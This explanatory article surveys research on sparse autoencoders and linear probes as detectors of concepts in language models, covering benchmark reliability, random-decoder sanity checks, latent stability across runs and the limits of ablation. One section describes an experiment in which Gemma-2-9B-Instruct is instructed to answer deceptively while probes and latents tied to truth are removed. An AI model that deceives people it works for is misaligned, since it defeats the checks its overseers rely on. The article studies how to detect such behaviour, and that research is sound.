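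SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to label. DeepMind's team found the question marks by reading through the latents that best separated their two classes, and might not have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

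They could also have found this without an SAE. When they ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation too. But an SAE makes it easier to notice several problems in the same dataset, because it separates the clues that a linear probe combines into one score.

In CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the group found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including sentences that the dataset labelled as correct, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes contradicted a quarter of the labels. On that quarter, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. It was therefore good at exposing bad labels, but across all 1,000 sentences the two methods were about equally accurate by the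 models' votes, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

Some concepts fall between these cases because people can name them but can't isolate them with labels. Marks gives the example of a classifier that is supposed to predict occupations from biographies but relies partly on gender. If no training examples separate gender from occupation, a researcher can't train a probe for gender alone, but can look for SAE latents that seem to represent gender and remove them. Marks considers such problems a more promising use of interpretability than ordinary classification, but acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also worked well in this example.

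Problems such as the missing question marks are properties of the data, as Smith and colleagues point out, so researchers don't always need an SAE for the model they plan to monitor. A team could use the SAEs already available for a small open model to inspect and correct a dataset, then use the corrected dataset to train a linear probe on a larger model.

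## How can a detector be checked when the true concepts are unknown?

Researchers can measure a detector's precision and recall with labelled examples, but nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, so there is nothing to check a whole dictionary of latents against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks: they create artificial data with features they chose, compare trained SAEs with partly random ones, repeat measurements and training runs, and change activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

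### Artificial data with known features

SynthSAEBench, the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, places its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features correlate and form hierarchies, as concepts in real text do. The program creates each activation vector in four steps:

1. Draw one random number per feature, with slight correlations between them. A feature is on if its number exceeds its threshold, which is 2 for a feature that should be on about 2.3% of the time.
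2. Switch off every child feature whose parent is off. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees and covers 10,880 of the features.
3. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
4. Give each remaining feature a magnitude and add up the directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because the same is probably true of SAEs trained on real models. They paired each latent with the true feature closest to its decoder direction and scored it as a detector of that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

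The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from labelled vectors and each had its own threshold, chosen to maximise F1, while a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. But wrong labels and features that aren't directions can't explain the gap, because this data has neither.

Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, reconstructed the vectors best but were poor detectors. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the true directions overlap more. The other SAEs explained less of the variance as the overlap grew, but the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their F1 fell. When directions overlap heavily, some latent nearly always points roughly along the unexplained remainder, whether or not its feature is present, and matching pursuit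 can use that latent to improve the fit.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results on simpler data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200. In a second version, the rarest features occurred in about 3 of every million inputs and the most common in about 6 of every hundred. TopK recovered 43% of these features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. All four SAEs still explained about 71% of the variance.

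One reason for the difference is that these features are more crowded. By the earlier estimate for linear reading, interference has a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45 times a typical magnitude, compared with √(34/768) = 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. Someone who knew all the true directions and counted a feature as active whenever its dot product exceeded 70% of a typical magnitude would get roughly 190 false alarms per input here, compared with 7 in SynthSAEBench. The rarest features here are also far rarer than the rarest in SynthSAEBench, which occur once in 2,000 inputs. The task was still possible, as TopK's 99.9% shows.

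A ranking of SAE designs on artificial data may partly reflect how well researchers tuned each one. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, with average similarities to the true directions of 0.64 and 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but on the same data they found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the reverse of Korznikov and colleagues' order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted several training settings to suit this data, whereas Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their first experiment.

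Tests on artificial data are better at revealing that a detector fails than at showing that it works. An SAE that fails when every feature is exactly a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features are probably not directions. But success on artificial data doesn't show that an SAE will work on a real model, because someone had to choose how often features occur, how they correlate and how much they overlap, and nobody knows the right values for a real model.

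### Would random directions do as well?

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues proposed a different test. If a high benchmark score means that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that can't learn them should score much lower. They created three restricted versions of each SAE:

- In the **frozen decoder**, the decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and offsets learn.
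- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder rows are random and never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on 500 million tokens, alongside ordinary SAEs, and compared them on standard tests. One was sparse probing with a single latent. Another, called RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

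| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On the probing tests, where guessing scores 0.50, the fully trained SAE's best latent does 22 points better than guessing and the frozen decoder's does 19 points better. The versions also scored similarly when a language model used descriptions of latents to predict where they fire, with 90% accuracy for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

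The large number of latents partly explains this. A typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given concept's direction, but the best of 73,728 random directions should reach about 0.09. Sparse probing uses labels to select the best latents, so it finds any that happen to be related to the concept.

However, the restricted SAEs are less random than their names imply. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and in two of the three versions it is trained without restrictions. A soft-frozen direction can also learn a good deal, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular one. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every concept's direction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers the largest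 possible cosine with a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every test. The version with a frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the one with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. Across two SAE designs and three combinations of model and layer, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons. Trained SAEs learn something useful for detection, but much less than their raw scores suggest.

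Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three restricted versions on the same data, repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and report the gap between the new SAE and each restricted version on every test. The frozen-encoder version is the most relevant to detectors because its latents activate along untrained directions.

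### Are the benchmark scores repeatable?

Small gaps between scores are meaningful only if the scores themselves are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He repeated each test five times on the same published SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each can distinguish them with 95% confidence:

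| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Predicting firing from descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder and trained SAE differed by about 0.03 on the five-dataset version. That difference would have been impossible to distinguish from noise with one run of each, and it was not statistically significant even across their three runs.

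The last two tests in the table measure what happens when researchers delete latents. In spurious correlation removal, they train a biased classifier, for example on data in which all the doctors are men, then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they train a probe for each of several professions, delete the latents that matter most to one probe, and check whether that probe loses more accuracy than the others.

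Both tests failed further checks. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and ran the tests at 28 points during training. When the tests deleted 500 latents, scores on both fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Chanin also ran versions of the tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, whose true quality is known. With 10 latents deleted, scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents deleted but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deleted, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

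Sparse probing was more reliable. When each probe used one latent, accuracy at detecting single features had a correlation of 0.70 with true quality. The most reliable version in the audit uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected to compare SAE probes with ordinary ones. Averaging over 113 datasets instead of 5 removes a lot of noise. The method also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise each probe's weights, so a poorly chosen penalty is less likely to distort the result.

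Even this version could barely distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, three times each. When he ran the 113-dataset test with 16 latents, a different kind scored best in each training run. Probing accuracy can also approach its maximum before an SAE's directions closely match the true ones. With 16 latents, almost all the SAEs trained on artificial data detected single features with over 99% accuracy, though the match between their directions and the true ones ranged from rather poor (0.56) to fairly good (0.79).

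Reconstruction error was more repeatable than any of these tests and separated the SAEs most clearly. But the matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench and were still poor detectors, so a very repeatable measurement can be a bad guide to quality.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If SAEs find the features that a model uses, training two of them on the same data should produce roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so they matched the latents of one SAE one-to-one with those of the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings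 gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

In Pythia-160M, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs overlapped more when they had fewer latents, were trained longer, or used an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

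Many unshared latents were as easy to describe as shared ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted when it fired with about 87% accuracy. Its closest available match in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words. A clear description is weak evidence that a latent is one of the model's own units, because another training run may divide the same activations into different latents that are just as easy to describe.

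Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. If a model has more features than an SAE has latents, each run may learn a different selection of real ones. Unstable latents may also be different coordinates for the same space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that supports the second explanation. That work found that the unstable latents lie in subspaces that recur from run to run and contribute little to reconstruction.

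Ghosh and colleagues also found that agreement between latents from different runs has little to do with benchmark scores. They compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data to one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of latents had a close match in the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet reconstruction and one-latent probing scores were already close to those of the larger run at 5 million tokens. Similarly, ConSDL's directions agreed better between runs but were no better as detectors.

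For a practical detector, disagreement between runs matters most when a latent is missing. If an SAE has no latent for some concept, a researcher can't conclude that the model doesn't represent that concept, because another run might well produce a latent for it.

### The yellow shovel

Even within one SAE, the set of active latents can change more than the text's meaning does. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stood for independent concepts, adding "yellow" should activate some new latents at the word "shovel" without deactivating many others.

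They built 200 sequences of this kind, with up to five adjectives added to each noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20–60% of the original latents switched off. The share increased with each adjective and was often higher in deeper layers. The main results come from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, but the trend was similar in models with up to 27 billion.

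When Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the previous layers, they found up to 60% of the lost latents active there, mostly on the noun. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80% had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. So the latents had usually faded rather than been strongly suppressed by the adjective. A detector that read several layers might catch some of them.

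Absorption could produce the same pattern if a "yellow shovel" latent replaced the "shovel" latent. But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between overlapping directions is too weak to explain losses this large.

Some losses aren't errors, since a latent that detects nouns directly after "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The model may also no longer need some properties of the noun once it has processed the adjective, and a TopK SAE has to lose a latent for each one it gains. The experiment counts changes in the whole set of latents, so it doesn't show which changes would harm a particular detector. Someone who relies on a latent to detect tools could run the same check on it by adding harmless adjectives to sentences about tools and measuring how far recall falls.

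### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A supervised probe with high accuracy might be detecting a concept that the model has represented, or it might be computing the answer from other information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Run" might always be an adverb and "the" always a verb. No model would have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control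 task.

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is only 0.1 points better on the real tags, and it can memorise random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes the word easier to identify, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

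*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that using random labels in a control task doesn't guarantee that the probe alone produces the accuracy, because the activations may already contain information the task needs. Word identity is one example. High accuracy on the control task may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe.

A good control tests for the specific shortcut that a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies vectors from a model's written reasoning, some of which help the model recover an answer when researchers transplant them. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe that predicts success could be detecting only position. One of the study's controls shuffles the success labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls'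 by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position. For a French probe, an equivalent control would shuffle the language labels among passages on the same topic.

### Decodable but unused

A selective probe can still detect information that the model never uses. When a model reads "The short man sat down", its activations may encode that "short" starts with S, although the task doesn't require spelling. Whether this matters depends on the detector's purpose. A filter for personal data only has to find the data. But a developer who wants to know whether a model is relying on a belief that its answer is false needs more than a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

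The earlier ablations of French neurons and of the S direction in the latent for "short" tested whether the model uses these representations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test for a probe that detects whether a factual statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They asked which of an SAE's 16,384 latents accounted for the probe's output, and whether the same latents affected the model's answer.

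They ranked the latents in two ways:

- **By alignment with the probe.** For a probe with weights w and a latent with decoder direction d, this is the absolute value of w·d.
- **By influence on the answer.** This is how much a tiny change in the latent's activation would change the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would have produced 0.6, so the rankings are related, but most of the latents that best match the probe are not the ones to which the answer is most sensitive. Tiwari and colleagues then removed the contributions of 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

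| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most influential by the second ranking | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

In the second and third rows, the latents most aligned with the probe had three times as much effect on its reading as the latents high in both rankings, but half as much effect on the answer. The probe-aligned latents also made up a larger part of the activation vector, so the size of the change doesn't explain their smaller effect on the answer.

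The result in the first row limits this conclusion. A latent's contribution to a probe's reading is its activation multiplied by w·d. A latent with a w·d of 0.9 that fires at 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a w·d of 0.3 that fires at 10 contributes 3. Alignment alone leaves out the activation. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents using both factors, without looking at the model's answers, they found the set with the largest effect on behaviour. The probe did contain useful information about causes, but its weights alone were a poor way to extract it.

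Despite the paper's title, the truth direction was also not merely decodable, since removing it entirely flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing the 16 latents high in both rankings did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents seem to push the model towards saying "True" rather than control whether it deceives.

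The random comparison is also rather weak, because most latents in an SAE are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. Tiwari and colleagues also chose latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing 28 latents that were high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 that were high only in the probe's. All these results come from one layer of one model, on one task.

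### What ablation can't prove

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that ablating a direction does not establish whether the model needed the concept, because the concept may remain after the direction is removed. This holds whether the model's performance drops or stays the same.

Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, so that the activation vector is (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read the answer from the second coordinate. If the rest of the model uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the information is still available. If it uses the second instead, its performance stays the same even though it depends on the concept.

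Jiang tested this on small networks trained on tasks such as counting open brackets. He deleted the probe's direction from the activations, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, one network lost close to a third of its accuracy when he removed the direction, though a new probe could still read the answer perfectly.

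A more thorough method, which other researchers developed earlier, repeats the deletion:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Delete all of these directions while the model runs, and compare the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

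This reversed some of the earlier conclusions. In a pretrained model that Jiang adapted to judge whether a string contains an odd number of ones, deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, while deleting the whole set of directions eliminated almost all of it. The 18.1% in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment also comes from removing one direction, so the model's total reliance on truth could be larger.

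The thorough method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a concept stored in some other form would survive. It may also delete directions that other concepts share. Deleting random directions shows how much damage to expect from removing that many dimensions, but not how much to expect from removing those shared directions. Interventions can also produce misleading effects. Jiang cites a 2024 result in which changing a subspace altered the output as though a feature had changed, when the intervention had instead activated a normally dormant pathway.

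Jiang also found that, in every pretrained model he tested, a probe worked best several layers after the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage. Someone who only wants to detect a concept should therefore choose the layer where the probe is most accurate on realistic data, even if deleting the direction there has little effect.
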